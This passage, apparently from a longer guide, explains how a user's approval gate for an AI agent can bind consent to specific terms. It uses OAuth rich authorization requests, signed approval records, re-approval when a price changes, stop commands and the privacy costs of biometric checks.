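Software can produce convincing pictures of faces, so iProov's check is only as reliable as its ability to tell them apart from real ones. Andrew Bud, iProov's chief executive, argues that agents "will never have faces", but the company's announcement includes no test results on how well the approval service detects fake ones. It also includes none on whether people read the action they are approving before they look into the camera.

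### Carrying the approval to the service

So far, only the gate has the details of what Ana approved. An ordinary access token may show the service that she allowed "payments", but not that she meant one payment of a certain size.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to include the details. The program that wants access sends a list called "authorization_details". Each entry has a type, which the service defines, and can name locations, actions, kinds of data and other limits. For Ana's sign-up, an entry might look like this (the type and the last two fields are invented):

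```
{
  "type": "open_account",
  "locations": ["https://api.prices.example/agents"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "plan": "free",
  "monthly_price": "0.00 USD"
}
```

The service's authorization server uses the entry to ask Ana for consent, then issues a token tied to the details she granted. The server must reject types and fields it doesn't recognise, so an agent can't add a limit that the service would silently ignore. The same list can travel in a CIBA request, so the details don't have to fit in the eight-character message.

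An entry that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos" requests permission for all four combinations. An agent that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two separate entries, one for each permission.

Token exchange, another OAuth standard, lets an agent act on Ana's behalf under its own identity, with both of them recorded, so the service can tell the agent's requests from hers. A bank can't tell them apart when a customer gives an agent her password. As Biometric Update points out, neither standard defines what a person may delegate, and the receiving system still has to enforce the limits.

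A service can also demand evidence of the user's approval before it accepts anything. *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, published by Biometric Update, describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof. When a participating service asks for evidence, the agent shows the user the requested act, and she authorizes it with a biometric check. A key in protected hardware then signs a statement linking her verified identity to the terms she approved. This would be much better evidence than a field set to "true". But it works only with participating services, and a price-tracking company has no obvious need to know Ana's verified identity.

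### The record of Ana's approval

Suppose Ana approves the free account with Prices Example at 9:02 on 30 October. Her gate might keep this record, which is an illustration and not a standard format:

| Field | Ana's record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 1042 | Prevents a retry from opening a second account |
| Agent | Ana's assistant on her laptop | Shows which program proposed the act |
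| Person | Ana | Shows who had to decide |
| Act | Open one account | Excludes upgrades, payments and further accounts |
| Destination | api.prices.example/agents | Excludes every other company |
| Data sent | ana@example.com and "Ana's assistant" | Excludes anything else in her files |
| Terms | Fingerprint of the customer terms she could open | Shows which version she accepted |
| Plan and price | Free, $0 a month | Sets what she agreed to pay |
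| Request displayed | Exact text of the approval request | Shows what she could have known |
| Answer | Yes, at 9:02 | Separates approval from silence |
| Evidence | Passkey with PIN, signing the fingerprint of the fields above | Ties the answer to this act |
| Expiry | 9:07 | Prevents later use |
| Use | None yet | Allows the act to run once |

The gate should store the approval record where the agent can't edit it. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, notes that many approvals are only clicks recorded in a database that the approval system's operator can change. It proposes that approvers sign with a key registered to them. A related draft by Schrock defines a record with fields for the approver, the approver's signature and a fingerprint of the act, plus an optional field for the policy that applied.

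The signature would matter most to Ana in a dispute with the service or the maker of her host. It would show that somebody used her passkey to approve these terms at $0, and it would no longer match the terms if either company changed the price afterwards.

### When the price goes up

At 9:04, before the gate has sent the sign-up, the agent learns that Prices Example has withdrawn its free plan. The cheapest plan now costs $9 a month, so the agent changes the plan in its proposal.

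The person, company, data and destination haven't changed, and the approval is unused with three minutes left. But the fingerprint now covers "$9 a month" instead of "$0", so the comparison fails and the gate holds the request. Ana had agreed to a free account, and this one would cost $108 over a year. The gate creates request 1043, shows her the old price beside the new one and waits. If she refuses or ignores it, the company receives nothing, and the gate closes request 1042 so that the agent can't return to it.

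The gate would miss a price change if the request didn't include the price. Suppose Ana approves a plan called "basic" when it costs $5 a month, and the agent sends only the plan's name. If the company raises the price to $9 a month one minute later, the request stays the same and its fingerprint still matches. The gate could look up the price again before sending the request, but the reliable solution is to include a maximum price in the request and have the service reject the sign-up if it would cost more.

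Services don't yet have a common way to explain such a rejection. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for insufficient authorization details, with instructions to fix them. Ana's gate could use those instructions to prepare a new request, but she would still have to approve it.

A strict fingerprint would also treat a drop to $4 as a mismatch, but a lower price shouldn't require another decision. The gate therefore needs a rule for each field. For example, the company must stay the same, while the price may fall but not rise. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there can be no standard method for comparing two sets of details, because each service defines its own fields. "Write" may include permission to read in some services but not in others. When a gate has no rule for a field, it should ask the user about any change.

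If the price rises a month after Ana signs up, the record can't prevent the higher charge, because the gate has already used the approval. She needs a spending limit on the account or wallet to protect her.

### Delay, lockout and personal data

For a few sign-ups a year, using a passkey takes Ana very little time, but delay is a problem when she's away. A CIBA request at Ping Identity expires after two minutes by default and five at most, so one sent at 3 a.m. would expire before she woke up. The gate should store the agent's proposal overnight and wait until she opens it, then check that the price and terms are still current before sending the request to her phone. Cloudflare's system can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running.

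The price tracker's nightly payments can't wait for Ana, so they run under limits she has already approved. Gervais wants the log to distinguish actions taken under an earlier approval from those the user has just approved. If the tracker pays ten cents at 3 a.m. on 4 November, the log should show that Ana approved the spending limit on 30 October, not that she approved the payment itself.

Stronger checks also lock out more legitimate users. iProov's listing on the British government's Digital Marketplace gives "in-production results" above 98% on iPhones and iPads and above 95% on the web. The listing doesn't define these results, but if they are success rates for genuine users, up to one web attempt in 20 fails. People also lose phones and security keys. NIST requires an alternative to biometric sign-in. The alternative needs to be about as strong as the original check, because an emailed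 link that anyone could open would make the face check pointless. A second passkey on another device would suit Ana well.

A user shouldn't have to pass these approval checks to stop an agent. A refusal from the wrong person usually causes a delay, while a wrongful approval may cost money or open an account that the user can't close. A gate can therefore accept "stop" from any device where the user is signed in, even if it requires a passkey for "yes". Under that rule, the messages Yue sent from her phone over four minutes would have been enough to stop the agent.

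Approval records also accumulate personal data. Even if Ana refused, her record contains her email address and the name of a company she was considering. Tsipursky recommends deciding in advance how long to keep such records and who may see them, and not keeping raw biometric images automatically.

A face check usually collects more data. Trust Stamp, which sells face checks to banks for approving agents' transactions, requires customers to enrol their biometric data first, according to Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions*. A privacy notice for iProov's own app, which is separate from its approval service, also lists the phone's model and identifier, its movement sensors and, if requested, the user's location. Ana would be giving one company her face data to control whether another gets her email address. With a passkey, her own device can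 check her fingerprint or face, and the service doesn't receive the biometric data.
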